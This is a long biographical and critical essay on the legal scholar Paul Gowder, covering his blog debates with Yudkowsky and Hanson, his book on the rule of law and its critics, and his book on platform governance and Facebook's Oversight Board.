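# Paul Gowder: his career in law, political science and platform governance

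## Legal practice, graduate study and early blogging, to 2012

Paul Gowder is an American legal scholar and political scientist who holds the Frederic P. Vose chair at Northwestern Pritzker School of Law in Chicago. His main subject is the rule of law, the requirement that people with power, whether officials or the rich and high-ranking, use it only as the law permits. He has also written about how companies such as Facebook and Amazon govern the people who use their services. Before this work, he was a civil rights and legal aid lawyer.

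### From legal aid to Stanford

Gowder's Northwestern Law faculty biography lists a BA from California State University, a JD (the American professional law degree) from Harvard and a PhD in political science from Stanford. He earned the BA at the university's Los Angeles campus, in the city where he grew up. He told an interviewer for Northwestern Law that he knew by about age ten or twelve that he would go to law school, and that he has always had "one foot in political science, one foot in law". As a lawyer he represented victims of police misconduct, predatory lending, job discrimination, unlawful eviction and domestic violence.

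The details of Gowder's years in legal practice are unclear. Northwestern Law gives no dates or employers for them, and no year for his Harvard degree. The interviewer mentioned that he had worked in Oregon, Washington DC and New Orleans, but not in which jobs. Brian Leiter, who runs the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, described Gowder as "making the transition from law study to grad school" in a short post titled *Paul Gowder has a blog…*, but did not mention his years in practice.

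Gowder received his doctorate in 2012. His dissertation, *An egalitarian theory of the rule of law* (Gowder 2012), argues that states need the rule of law to treat their citizens as equals. The conventional view had been that its purpose is to protect their liberty. Of the four chapters, one defends the egalitarian account, one criticises the liberty account, and two apply the theory to classical Athens and the United Kingdom. His primary adviser was the political philosopher Joshua Cohen, and the other three were James Fearon, a political scientist, Avner Greif, an economic historian, and Josiah Ober, a historian of ancient Greece. In a 2008 blog comment, Gowder had urged readers to look up Cohen's paper "The Arc of the Moral Universe" because it was "brilliant".

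Gowder (2016) records in the *Acknowledgments* to his first book that two Stanford fellowships helped pay for his dissertation. In 2011 and 2012 he gave job talks at the law faculties of Virginia, Hastings in California, Washington University in St. Louis and Iowa, which hired him.

### A defence of bias

Gowder posted on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of human reasoning, on 28 November 2006, when it was eight days old. The blog had a few dozen authors by its own account, but most posts came from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about artificial intelligence. Gowder was not a prominent contributor. He wrote one of the 48 posts in LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias*, a wiki list covering 20 November to 14 December 2006. About a year later, Yudkowsky (2007), in *misc meta*, named the eight people with ten or more posts, and Gowder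 was not among them.

It is unclear how many posts and comments he wrote. Most are comments, which LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky founded in 2009, keeps without dates under the title *All of Paul_Gowder's Comments + Replies*. They cover statistics, free will, moral progress and whether betting on elections is rational. They are quick and often funny, and he changed his mind in them more than once.

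Gowder's 2006 post, *(In)cautious defense of bias*, listed four ways in which bias might do some good. The first relied on chance. Every society's methods for finding truth are incomplete (Socrates, for example, had no probability theory), so even the best current methods cannot reach some truths. Gowder compared the beliefs that those methods recommend to an evolutionarily stable strategy, a pattern of behaviour that no rare mutation can displace. A creature that picked its beliefs at random 0.001% of the time would occasionally hit on a truth that its society's methods could not have reached, and if that belief helped it to survive, natural selection might spread the belief.

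The second benefit was that one bias can dislodge another. Gowder supposed, for the sake of argument, that religious bias drove Luther, that the conflict between Protestants and Catholics loosened the Church's hold on thought, and that this made room for the Enlightenment when reasoned argument alone might never have done so. He added that he had just invented this history and had no idea whether it was true.

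The next benefit involved self-fulfilling beliefs. A belief that is false now might become true if enough people held it, and might then leave everyone better off, including the people who were tricked into it at the start. Gowder's example was the belief that people are generally altruistic. No individual has a reason to adopt it first, so he saw a collective action problem, in which each person's sensible choice leaves the group worse off. For the last benefit, Gowder suggested that perhaps we need someone around who systematically gets conditional probability wrong. He drew on John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* that even a view known to be false is worth hearing, because people sharpen their understanding of the truth by refuting it.

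A commenter, whose name no longer appears on the page, objected that a creature choosing its beliefs at random shows variance, not bias. This is a standard distinction in statistics. A biased scale reads two pounds heavy every time, while a noisy one is off by a different amount at each weighing. Three days earlier on the same blog, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined a bias as something that pushes beliefs systematically in one direction, so Gowder had little basis for arguing that the word was vague.

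The commenter also thought the mechanism hopeless, because there are vastly more ways to be wrong than right and a random number generator will nearly always produce gibberish. Beliefs that help people have children need not be true, and children may not inherit them intact. Even if the mechanism worked, it would be much better to draw conclusions from census data on what people believe and how many children they have than to wait thousands of generations for selection.

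This seems right, but it addresses only one of the four. The commenter didn't discuss Luther's zeal, the rosy view of human nature or the person who can't do conditional probability, which are all cases of systematic error. These have their own problems. Mill's argument, for example, gives no reason to preserve any particular bias if people already make plenty of mistakes without encouragement. Gowder apparently wrote the short, mild reply under the comment. He said he had meant only "a thin sketch of some preliminary and loosely related thoughts", and he offered to develop each point separately.

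### Torture and dust specks

In 2007 Yudkowsky asked the blog's readers whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a speck of dust in the eye, which would irritate them only for a moment. The notation 3^^^3 stands for a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, more than seven trillion levels high. Yudkowsky held that the specks were worse, and Hanson agreed.

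Gowder found this exasperating, and told Hanson that it looked obvious only to people who accepted three claims. The first was that pleasure and pain can easily be added up across people and times. The second was that all pleasures and pains fall on a single scale, so that enough of any one kind equals a given amount of any other. The third was that morality requires us to choose the world with more pleasure and less pain. He wrote that philosophers dispute all three claims, and that almost none who have thought about them accept all three.

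A reader who had studied moral philosophy for years questioned Gowder's head-count, saying they knew of professionals who would side with Yudkowsky. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument does not need suffering to grow in proportion to the number of victims. Even if it grew only as the hundredth root of that number, so that it took 2^100 people with specks in their eyes to make twice the suffering of one, the total for 3^^^3 people would still far exceed the torture.

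That works only against someone who grants that the specks add up across people, and Gowder did not. Slapping a hundred people once each, he wrote, is not the same as slapping one person a hundred times: "The first is a series of slaps. The second is a beating." He allowed that specks might accumulate within one life, so that a speck every tenth of a second, for long enough, might be as bad as a stubbed toe, but he held that no number of specks spread over separate people could amount to torture.

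Gowder's slap example is vivid, but it proves less than he wanted. It shows that a hundred slaps to one person are more than a hundred times as bad as one slap, presumably because each new slap lands on somebody already hurt and frightened. Yudkowsky could accept that. Gowder needed a reason to think that the badness of slaps to *different* people stops growing at some point, or never adds up to a total at all, and the example doesn't provide one.

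When the discussion turned from specks to involuntary nipple piercings, Gowder conceded that some number of them would add up to fifty years of torture, though it might take more people than the earth could support. He wondered why his intuition was different there. If piercings to separate people add up, the separateness of people can't be the only thing wrong with adding specks. The smallness of the harm must matter too, and he couldn't explain why.

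The underlying disagreement was about method. Gowder thought that some moral judgments, such as that slavery and genocide are wrong, are more certain than any argument against them. He compared these judgments to "here is a hand", the philosopher G. E. Moore's reply to people who doubt that the external world exists. On this view, judgments about cases are evidence that a moral theory has to fit. He pressed Yudkowsky on where utilitarian principles came from, if not from intuitions of the same sort.

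Yudkowsky (2008) answered Gowder by name in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, published that January. He readily agreed that morality rests on intuitions, and wrote that removing them all would leave only a rock. But he argued that people also have intuitions about how to correct their intuitions, and that the ones about quantity badly need correcting. He cited an Israeli experiment in which people gave far more towards treatment for one sick child than for a group of eight that included the child, although the sum needed was the same. He attributed this to the brain's failure to multiply, and rejected the inference that saving seven more children makes a rescue less valuable.

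He complained, fairly, that Gowder had not said what he meant by "utilitarianism", and listed seven possible meanings. One that he accepted, under the slogan "Shut up and multiply", was that two independent harms to different people are exactly twice as bad as one. He argued that the value of saving a life here should not depend on how many people are alive on the other side of the planet. If each life counts the same regardless of circumstances, saving three lives is worth three times as much as saving one.

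The experiments don't settle the matter. They compare different numbers of the same thing, such as children or lives, and Gowder could agree that it is better to save 50,000 people than 5,000 while doubting that a speck and a torture session belong on one scale. Yudkowsky had a separate argument against that doubt. He argued that if no number of specks could outweigh any chance of torture, specks should never influence any decision, since every choice slightly affects the chance of something terrible. He borrowed an observation from the computer scientist Peter Norvig about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose First Law forbids harm to humans. If that law had strict priority over the other two, nobody would ever see a robot act on them. This is a strong argument against ranking harms in strict tiers, but a weaker one against the view that small harms to different people count only up to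 some limit.

Yudkowsky also warned that people who refuse to multiply end up with circular preferences, which others can exploit through a "money pump", a series of trades that each look good to the victim but together leave the victim poorer. Gowder had already called such cases contrived and said they never happen in the real world.

He probably never answered in full. He said that he would have to write "another of my own posts on this (hadn't I already?)" when he had time, "which might be never". At one point he told Yudkowsky that he had written and saved a response, and asked him to approve it. Later he said that he thought he owed Yudkowsky a "surreply", a lawyer's word for an answer to a reply, but that he was really busy, and there is no sign that he wrote it.

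People were still arguing about the example in March 2026, when the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog took Yudkowsky's side in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*. A reader commenting on the post at the Effective Altruism Forum objected, much as Gowder had, that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are isolated events that never combine. In a follow-up, *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, the blogger made an argument by small steps that Gowder never had to face in this form. The blogger argued that some large number of people in very slightly cooler water is worse than one person in boiling water, that a still larger number in slightly cooler water is worse again, and so on down to water that is barely uncomfortable. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find the step at which numbers stop mattering, or else deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the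 next. Gowder had granted that piercings can add up to torture, so for him the break would have to fall somewhere between a piercing and a speck.

### What to ask of a superintelligence

The exchange that bears most on Gowder's later work began with *The Bedrock of Fairness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a dialogue posted on 3 July 2008. In it, three characters find a pie in a forest clearing and quarrel over how to divide it. Yancy thinks equal thirds are fair whatever anyone says, Zaire claims half, and Xannon wants to settle the matter by consensus, averaging everyone's idea of fairness. In his first comment, Gowder asked "What's the point?" and pointed out that political philosophers had already written a huge literature on fair procedure.

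Yudkowsky replied that he had a different audience in mind. He wanted to build what he called a Friendly AI, a superintelligence that acts for humanity's good, and people kept asking him "Friendly to who?" He feared that political philosophers wrote "for humans by humans", so he asked how anyone could use standard political philosophy to specify a machine that could work out moral questions only after someone told it exactly what to compute.

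Gowder said that the question was fascinating and had no standard answer, and he offered two possible answers. The first was to assume that moral questions have answers a superintelligence could find, and to let it find them. Yudkowsky dismissed this because it assumed away the hard part. The second was a kind of ideal democracy, which Yudkowsky thought had a "primitive resemblance" to his own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better.

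Gowder had read the proposal and noticed the likeness. He thought it "basically correct" but wanted a different justification for it. He said the aim should be to model and improve one morally important feature of human beings, their responsiveness to reasons, rather than merely to model what humans would do. A machine's prediction of what people would choose doesn't explain why anyone should obey those choices. Gowder's answer would be that people who respond well to reasons are more likely to get the matter right.

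Yudkowsky asked, "Responsiveness to which reasons?" He argued that for every possible mind that takes some fact as a reason to value a thing, another possible mind takes the same fact as a reason to value the opposite. Gowder replied that either all the relevant minds would agree after a good enough process of reasoning, in which case the superintelligence should reproduce that process, or they would not, in which case there is no basis for asking it the question and "we might as well flip a coin". In a later comment on another of Yudkowsky's dialogues, Gowder argued that some possible minds also do mathematics and logic differently, so if the existence of differing minds undermines morality, it undermines everything else too.

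Yudkowsky then raised a harder case, in which people would reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they heard the arguments. Gowder treated this as the same kind of question. In his view, either some ordering is justified or none is, and if none is, people have to settle the matter among themselves before they have anything to give the machine. In such cases, Gowder wrote, politics is "really deeply prior to the workings of a superintelligence". He added that Aristotle was right to call it the ruling science.

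Yudkowsky then asked whether an ordering could be called the rational one if 98% of humans, under 98% of the ways one might extrapolate their thinking, would choose it and call it uniquely correct. He also asked what procedure would settle that question if Gowder would not answer it himself. Gowder replied that this was why the problem was "irreducibly social". He said that no procedure yields a justified answer, so the best anyone can do is take what people accept at the time in the society that creates the superintelligence.

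Gowder had the better of the argument about where the regress ends. If Yudkowsky sets the threshold at 98%, or at 60%, he has made a decision for everyone, and it remains a decision however much computing power is used. But "what is socially accepted" also needs a procedure for deciding who counts and how much agreement is enough, and Gowder did not propose one. His answer also favours whichever society builds the machine first. People everywhere else would live under basic rules they had no part in choosing, which is an odd position for an egalitarian to accept. Neither man discussed this, though another commenter, Lake, suggested that few things would resolve a political problem faster than the backing of an all-powerful mind.

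## The University of Iowa and the first book, 2012 to 2020

Gowder taught law at the University of Iowa from 2012 to 2020, as an associate professor until 2017 and then as a professor, according to Northwestern Law. He spent 2014–15 as a member of the School of Social Science at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and was a visiting professor at Boston University in the fall of 2019. *GRoLC member's brief CV*, a profile from the European Public Law Organization, also lists courtesy appointments at Iowa in philosophy and political science, and consulting for Facebook in 2018 and 2019.

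His main work from these years is *The Rule of Law in the Real World* (Gowder 2016), which Cambridge University Press published in February 2016 and made free to read online. The book grew out of his dissertation, three articles and a book chapter, and Gowder thanks the Institute for supporting the last months of writing.

In *What is the Rule of Law Good For?*, a review of the book, Andrew Koppelman (2020) noted that almost everyone thinks the rule of law is good for individual liberty and economic growth, but people measure it in very different ways. Philosophers and lawyers look for stable and predictable law. The World Bank considers things like how quickly courts settle disputes, and others treat the rule of law as the protection of property. Gowder objected that a tyranny could protect its elite's property while running show trials and making people disappear.

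He kept his dissertation's view that the rule of law serves equality, and argued that the rule of law doesn't require any particular institution. Britain has it without a written constitution, and a country could have it without private property. But he argued that something must stop even kind officials from abusing their power if they change their minds.

### Regularity, publicity and generality

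Gowder sets out three principles, each building on the one before. The first, regularity, allows officials to use or threaten force only when existing and reasonably specific rules, read reasonably and in good faith, authorise it. The opening chapter, *The rule of law* (Gowder 2016), uses Caligula, who could have people killed for his own amusement, as an example of a ruler without such limits.

No rule is perfectly specific, so Gowder asks how easily an official could use a vague one to threaten people. American governments may take private land for public purposes if they pay just compensation. Those terms are vague, but the process is slow and independent judges scrutinise it. A rule that let police arrest people "whenever it is just" would be about as vague, but an officer could use it in seconds against anyone who annoyed him.

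Publicity requires that people can find out what the rules are, that officials explain on request how the rules permit their actions, and that the person they are acting against can argue back, normally in public. The American no-fly list violates this requirement because officials keep secret the standards they follow when they put someone on it.

Gowder admits that regularity and publicity are really one idea. He imagines a King Rex who writes his laws in a private language. Judges and armed nobles might have the power to make Rex obey, but they can't tell when he has broken his own law, so nothing constrains him. If only officials can read the language, they can correct a police officer who misapplies the law, but the public can't correct officials as a class. Gowder keeps the two principles apart because some societies have never bound their rulers with rules, while others have done so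 with rules that nobody outside the government could see.

Generality forbids officials from making irrelevant distinctions between people, either in the laws or in how they use their discretion. The model example of a violation in *Generality and hierarchy* (Gowder 2016) is the literacy test that Southern states used under Jim Crow, the system of legal segregation, to keep Black Americans from voting.

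It is hard to say what makes a distinction irrelevant. *The strong version of the rule of law* (Gowder 2016) compares a law that reserves the front seats of a bus for disabled people with one that sends Black people to the back. Both laws sort people into groups, and Gowder argues that no test based only on wording can tell them apart. Suppose a legislature may not write a law against Thomas Wentworth by name. It could write one against whoever lives at his address, and if that is no better, it is hard to see why the legislature may single out his whole family, a city or a race.

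The economist Friedrich Hayek suggested that lawmakers should not know whom a law will affect. But lawmakers who order all redheads into the army know whom they are affecting, even if they can't name any of them. The rule "treat like cases alike" doesn't help either, because any two people are alike in some ways and different in others.

Gowder's own test is whether public reasons can justify the distinction. The term comes from the philosopher John Rawls and means reasons that people could accept as free and equal citizens. A law meets the test if such a reason is available, whatever the legislators were thinking. To decide that, Gowder looks at how members of the community would have to regard the people affected in order to make sense of the law.

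This makes the test depend on a community's own understanding of how to treat an equal, which may be badly wrong. The test works well for Jim Crow, because everyone in the South knew that sending Black passengers to the back of the bus marked them as inferior, but it would work less well for an unfair rule so ordinary that hardly anyone sees it as an insult. The legal scholar Chad Flanders had a related worry. He asked of Gowder's irrelevant distinctions, "But irrelevant to whom?", and thought that the rule of law should probably be limited to regularity and publicity.

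### Why the rule of law serves equality

Gowder argues that regularity and publicity make officials and ordinary people equals, and that generality makes ordinary people equal to one another. When regularity and publicity fail, the result is what he calls hubris and terror.

Hubris is the claim to be a superior sort of person. Suppose a defendant asks a judge why she is going to jail. If the judge says he doesn't like her, he treats her as an inferior. If he says she is dangerous, he at least gives a reason, but he alone decides which reasons are good enough. If he cites a law, Gowder thinks he treats her as an adult, because he is relying on the judgment of legislators and earlier judges, an appeal court can check him, and she can argue that he has misread the law.

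Terror is the fear people feel when officials can hurt them at will. A Soviet citizen who passed a KGB officer in the street had good reason to cringe, whether or not the officer meant any harm. Secret rules binding the officer would not have helped, because the citizen couldn't know them. Gowder took much of this from an ancient critic of Athenian democracy, now known as Pseudo-Xenophon, who complained that slaves in Athens would not step aside for citizens. Slaves were afraid in Sparta, where a citizen could hit any of them.

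One objection is that a law might authorise terror, for example by letting judges issue torture warrants. Gowder replies that American prisons inflict forms of torture, such as punitive solitary confinement, but people in privileged neighbourhoods don't live in fear of prison because they expect to stay out unless they commit a crime, and to get a hearing first. Secret warrants would bring back the fear, but they would breach publicity. He concludes that regularity and publicity do some good even in a dictatorship that punishes dissent, because dissidents at least get trials and know what to expect.

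This seems too generous. A government could publish a law that punishes any criticism with torture, give every defendant a proper hearing, and still terrify its people. Notice and a hearing protect people from surprise, but surprise is only part of what makes a state frightening.

### How people hold officials to the law

Officials command the police and the army, so it is not obvious why they would obey the law. Gowder argues that other people make them obey, and that those people must act together to do so.

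Someone who resists an official alone will almost certainly lose, but if enough people resist at once, the official will probably lose. Each person's best choice therefore depends on what the others will do, and someone who expects them to stay at home is better off staying at home too, even if everyone hates the official. Anger is not a reliable guide to when the others will act, because people disagree about what counts as abuse, such as whether a particular tax is fair or amounts to theft.

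Public law gives people a shared signal that an official has broken the rules. If everyone knows that officials may not jail people without trial, everyone will recognise such a jailing as a breach and expect others to do the same. Open courts help in less obvious cases, because the official has to give reasons, the victim can dispute them, and the people watching can come to a common view of who is right.

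They also have to be willing to act on that view, and they may be tempted to look away when they dislike the victim. If I expect my neighbours to look away when I am the victim, I have little reason to take risks for them. Gowder thought that people will commit to acting only if they can see that the law protects their equal standing. He therefore predicted, in *The logic of commitment* (Gowder 2016), that the rule of law should last longer where the law is more equal.

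Gowder examined the prediction with a computer simulation, which he wrote in the programming language R and ran on Iowa's computing cluster. He was unsure whether its results counted as new evidence. A simulation can show that a conclusion follows from assumptions about how people behave, but not whether those assumptions are true.

For the book's last chapter, Gowder built a trial scale for scoring countries on the rule of law. He used raw data from the World Justice Project, which publishes its own country rankings, and compared his scores with other measures of political well-being. He also advised development agencies to strengthen existing local ways of restraining power instead of exporting Western courts.

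### The Athenian amnesty

Gowder's main historical case is democratic Athens, which had perhaps 30,000 full citizens and many more non-citizens. *Isonomia* (Gowder 2016), a chapter named after the Greek word for equality under law, describes the Athenian courts. Juries of 200 to 500 citizens, chosen by lot, decided each case in full, and nobody could appeal. Most officials served for a year and then faced a hearing where people could accuse them of misconduct. Any citizen could go to court to challenge an illegal decree of the assembly, where all male citizens could vote.

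Aristocrats who resented the democracy overthrew it twice, in 411 and 404 BC. The second regime, the Thirty Tyrants, was especially bloody. After the democrats returned to power in 403, they granted an amnesty to nearly everyone who had taken part, and they kept it. This is surprising, because they had every reason to want revenge and to get rid of people who had betrayed them. They had also used the courts against suspected oligarchs before.

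In *The logic of coordination* (Gowder 2016), he argues that the democrats had learned from the coups that their system could not survive without the rule of law. Speakers in Athenian courts often said that the laws made ordinary citizens strong, and that citizens made the laws strong by defending them. But each democrat had to worry that the others didn't really believe this, or would give in to temptation when they faced an old enemy.

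Gowder thinks the juries solved this problem. Anyone could promise to respect the amnesty, but a jury that let a former oligarch go was giving something up, presumably its chance of revenge. The verdict was public, and the jury was large enough to be some evidence about the citizens as a whole. As such verdicts accumulated, the democrats learned to trust one another, and each knew that the others had too. Gowder then used game theory to turn the case into a lightly formalised general model of any state that relies on its public to enforce the law.

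The explanation is ingenious, but trust may not be the only reason people kept the amnesty. The council executed one citizen without trial for trying to take private revenge. Gowder acknowledges that the execution breached the rule of law, but it may also have frightened others into compliance.

Classicists have also doubted that Athens had the rule of law. Adriaan Lanni argued that juries often decided cases on informal social norms. Gowder answered that she had sorted those norms into six clear categories, so they must have been definite enough to limit what juries did. He added that no small group of jurors could convict out of spite, because a conviction would need hundreds of votes.

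Federica Carugati objected that two sets of norms would make verdicts unpredictable. Gowder replied that the same people voted in the assembly and sat on the juries, so the laws and the norms probably agreed. He offered this only as the most plausible assumption in the absence of evidence. It isn't a safe assumption, because angry people can ignore a rule they voted for when calm, as the Athenians did when they illegally tried and executed their generals after a victory.

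As Gowder says, Athens also failed the test of generality for women, foreigners and slaves. It came much closer to treating rich and poor citizens equally. This suggests a limit to his prediction about equal law. A legal system may last a long time if it satisfies the people who can defend it, even if they are a minority of those it rules.

### Robin West and other critics

In 2018 the *Saint Louis University Law Journal* published several responses to the book. In *The Rule of Law, Democracy, and Obedience to Law*, the philosopher Colleen Murphy called its synthesis of different fields "brilliant". In *Paul Gowder's Rule of Law*, Robin West, a law professor at Georgetown, called the book "terrific" and thought it largely successful, but she listed more reservations than the other admirers, disagreeing with Gowder about poverty, generality and private violence.

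Gowder had argued that extreme poverty can breach generality. A law against sleeping under bridges applies to rich and poor alike, but a person with nowhere else to sleep can't obey it. On his account, such people can make sense of the law only by accepting that they matter less than others. The same goes for a law against theft where people must steal to eat. A state that enforces property rights must therefore make sure everyone has enough to live on without breaking the law.

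West replied that this deals only with poverty severe enough to force people into crime. The historian Morton Horwitz had worried that the rule of law stops governments from using their power to help the poor more broadly, because treating rich and poor differently seems to violate generality. A state could give everyone food and a bed and still leave much misery. West also thought that Gowder needed a further argument to show that the rule of law requires welfare rights at all, though she called his existing argument a terrific place to start.

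In *Resisting the Rule of Men*, Gowder (2018) answered the point about redistribution only in a footnote. He said that politics blocks redistribution far more often than the rule of law does, and that the rule of law gives the left an argument against taking money from the poor, as Ferguson, Missouri, did by fining Black residents for trivial offences. This may well be right about the real world, but West was also asking whether the ideal itself, as Hayek and others understand it, counts against redistribution. Gowder could have used his own test to give a better answer, since a tax that falls more heavily on the rich is easy to justify with public reasons.

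West also asked why Gowder needed generality when he could simply say that laws must respect people's equal worth. Gowder answered with an imaginary Iowa statute that imposes a 100% wealth tax on Paul Gowder from next month. The rule is public and specific, and he could plan around it by fleeing the state, but nobody would call it the rule of law. If a law against one named man is unacceptable, he argued, so is the same law against Black people. This is a good reason to demand more than predictable rules, but it doesn't show that "generality" is the best name for what is missing, which was much of West's complaint.

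Gowder and West disagreed most sharply over private violence. Gowder had said that the rule of law governs states because they have overwhelming force and claim a right to obedience. West agreed that it binds only the state, but thought it requires the state to protect people from one another. In her view, a woman whose husband beats her while the police do nothing lives under his rule rather than the law's, whether or not the police are discriminating. She thought the same of people in a neighbourhood run by gangs because the police lack money.

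Gowder did look for discrimination. He discussed Sam Hose, a Black man whom a Georgia mob burned to death in 1899. Murphy had suggested that officials could not always have stopped such mobs. Gowder pointed out that in the same period the governor sent a National Guard regiment to protect a white murderer from lynching. He added that if the Ku Klux Klan had been too strong for the government, the Klan had become the state, and the rule of law applied to it directly.

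Gowder found violence against women a harder case. Well-meaning prosecutors might drop rape cases because they expect juries to disbelieve the victims. He compared them to shop owners who refused to hire Black staff because customers would object, and suggested that the state must pursue such cases even when it is likely to lose. He called this answer "weak and underdeveloped". By the end he wondered whether the rule of law should apply to all "systematized violent coercion", by states or by others, though he doubted he could distinguish it from ordinary crime.

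Gowder resisted going further because judges had accused Martin Luther King Jr. and lunch-counter protesters of threatening the rule of law, and he did not want to put sit-ins in the same category as secret police. That concern is not an argument against West, because she wanted to place the duty on the state, not on protesters. His suggestion about rape prosecutions is already close to her view.

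In the same essay, he also withdrew a claim that judges' impartiality depends on generality, and said he had come to think that states may owe public reasons even to foreigners abroad.

Koppelman, whose review appeared in March 2020, was as enthusiastic as West. He said he would probably assign the book alongside the classics of legal philosophy. His main criticism was that Gowder had too readily accepted the claim that mass incarceration in America exists to enforce racial hierarchy. He thought this ignored the rise in crime from the 1960s and the support of many Black Americans for tougher punishment. Koppelman disclosed that Gowder was about to join his faculty at Northwestern, but said that when he wrote the review, the two had never met or corresponded.

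### Legal technology

Gowder also asked what technology could do for people who can't afford lawyers. *Transformative legal technology and the rule of law* (Gowder 2018) distinguishes two kinds of legal technology. One, which he calls "cheaper lawyers", does work that lawyers already do. The other, "transformative artificial legal cognition", brings legal reasoning into situations where paying a human lawyer would never make economic sense. For example, it might help a tenant decide whether to sign an ordinary lease. Gowder expected most of the gains in equal access to justice to come from the second kind.

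The article's catalogue entry lists artificial intelligence among its subjects, and the article is concerned with using AI to put legal reasoning where there was none before. It also bears on the dispute about private power. Gowder cited it in his reply to West and the others when he suggested that the rule of law could help explain what is wrong with the contracts that landlords, monopolistic employers and large companies impose on people. His two kinds of technology are not sharply separated, however, because if software makes legal advice cheap enough, people will start to use it where no one would have hired a lawyer.

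## Platform work and The Networked Leviathan, 2018 to 2024

While teaching at Iowa, Gowder began advising Facebook, which later renamed itself Meta. According to the European Public Law Organization (EPLO), he advised on election integrity and the design of the Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions about users' posts. In his third book, *The Networked Leviathan*, Gowder (2023) thanks Nicole Bonoff for recruiting him to work with Facebook's Civic Integrity team and describes himself as "embedded" there in 2018. He also worked with a policy research team.

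It is unclear how much he shaped the Board. He and Radha Iyengar Plumb, Facebook's director of product policy research, wrote a report on how public and private bodies around the world review decisions, which Facebook published in June 2019 as an appendix to its public consultation. They suggested that review bodies tend to build up informal precedents even without formal power to set them. Gowder (2023) discloses in *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point*, the book's chapter on the Board, that Facebook paid him for the report. Most sources call him a consultant. Surya Gowda, a student editor who reviewed the book for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, quotes him describing himself as something of an "in-house democratic theorist".

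Gowder was later a founding fellow of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit network of people who do "integrity work", the industry's name for limiting fraud, election interference, violence and other abuse on a company's services. He sat on its board from 2021 to 2024. Such a network can tell the public and policymakers what its members have learned, but the members' confidentiality agreements with employers limit what they can share. In the book's conclusion, Gowder argued that courts should refuse to enforce those agreements on matters of public concern, and disclosed that this would benefit the institute.

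### What platforms don't know and can't resist

Cambridge University Press published *The Networked Leviathan* in July 2023 and made it free to read online. Gowder uses "platform" to mean an internet service where people deal with one another and the company takes a share of the value through commissions or advertising. Such a company has to govern its users. If Amazon let buyers and sellers cheat each other, people would stop trading there and Amazon would lose its commissions.

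Gowder limited the book to harms that the companies themselves would rather avoid. He guessed, for example, that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, would give up 15% of his Facebook fortune if a genie offered to undo the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar in return. Gowder argued that companies fail to prevent such disasters because they know too little about distant users, put short-term profits first, and give in to political threats.

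Myanmar is Gowder's main example of missing knowledge. By 2017 nearly everyone online there used Facebook, and the army used it to spread propaganda against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Facebook had not built the capacity to moderate posts in Burmese. Robert Gorwa, who studies platform regulation, wrote in a review that part of the difficulty was that most people in Myanmar typed in a font called Zawgyi, which Facebook's monitoring systems could not read. The P2P Foundation's "Networked Leviathan" quotes the review at length.

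In 2014, many of Facebook's content moderators worked in the Philippines for a subcontractor. Yet two years later, Rodrigo Duterte's use of Facebook to threaten his opponents apparently took the company by surprise. The moderators presumably knew a good deal about Philippine politics, but they had no way to tell headquarters what they knew and no reason to try. Gowder thought he might be the first person to point this out.

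As for self-control, Gowder recounts that during Donald Trump's presidency Facebook executives were lenient toward misinformation from Breitbart News because they did not want to "start a fight with Steve Bannon", Breitbart's chairman. Giving in to such threats can be costly later. Advertisers left YouTube in 2017 after finding their ads on extremist videos.

Counterfeit goods on Amazon involve both problems. The book's description counts fake N95 masks, sold during the pandemic, among the harms of bad governance. Amazon can't easily tell which goods are fake, and Gowder accepts that paying experts to inspect every item would ruin it. But Amazon also earns money on each undetected fake, so it has less reason to look. Counterfeits hurt Amazon in the long run, and Nike and Birkenstock stopped selling there directly because of them. Gowder says it is hard to tell whether such a company is unable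 or unwilling to act, and he wanted a remedy that would work either way. For the masks, that would presumably mean giving buyers and honest sellers a quick way to report fakes, and letting people with no stake in Amazon's commission help decide what to remove.

### Why he would not remake the industry by force

In *The Enterprise of Platform Governance Development* (2023), Gowder compares platforms to weak states. When a state can't govern its territory, richer countries sometimes help it build courts and other institutions, and he proposes treating platforms the same way.

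He doubted that breaking up the companies would help. Large companies have experienced policy staff, a lot of data for training their moderation software, and a mass audience they don't want to disgust. Smaller ones such as Parler and Gab can make money from people who want misinformation. He also rejected regulating platforms as if they were electricity companies, because he did not think that a lack of competition caused the governance problems.

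He didn't trust governments to write the rules themselves either, since many would use the power to silence opponents. Even well-meant laws can have bad effects. American copyright law, for example, encourages platforms to take down copied material quickly, and YouTube went further by building software that finds it automatically. Some police officers then began playing Taylor Swift songs when people filmed them, apparently hoping that YouTube would remove the videos.

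Gowder saw some use for antitrust law, especially as a threat, and suggested making it easier for companies from poorer countries to compete. He said he lacked the expertise to be confident about this.

Gowder makes his case look stronger than it is by leaving out conflicts between companies and the public. Many people who want to remake the industry object to its business model, which rewards whatever keeps users looking at advertisements. Gowder declines to judge that objection, writing "First, let's solve the genocides and coup attempts". Yet he grants later in the book that designing for "engagement" may be responsible for some of the worst content on social media. If so, the business model he sets aside causes part of what he wants to fix first.

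### What the Oversight Board can do

Facebook modelled the Oversight Board loosely on the US Supreme Court and put almost $300 million into a trust to keep the Board independent. The Board issued its first decisions in January 2021. The company must follow its rulings on individual posts and accounts, but not its advice on policy.

Gowder's best evidence for the Board is its decision on Trump. Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely after his supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A few months earlier, during protests against police violence, it had left up his post saying "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", reportedly because Zuckerberg decided to. Gowder therefore saw the suspension as an emergency act, not an ordinary use of the rules. He thought it was plainly necessary, but it raised a problem he associated with Carl Schmitt, the Nazi legal theorist, who held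 that a sovereign must be able to set the law aside in an emergency.

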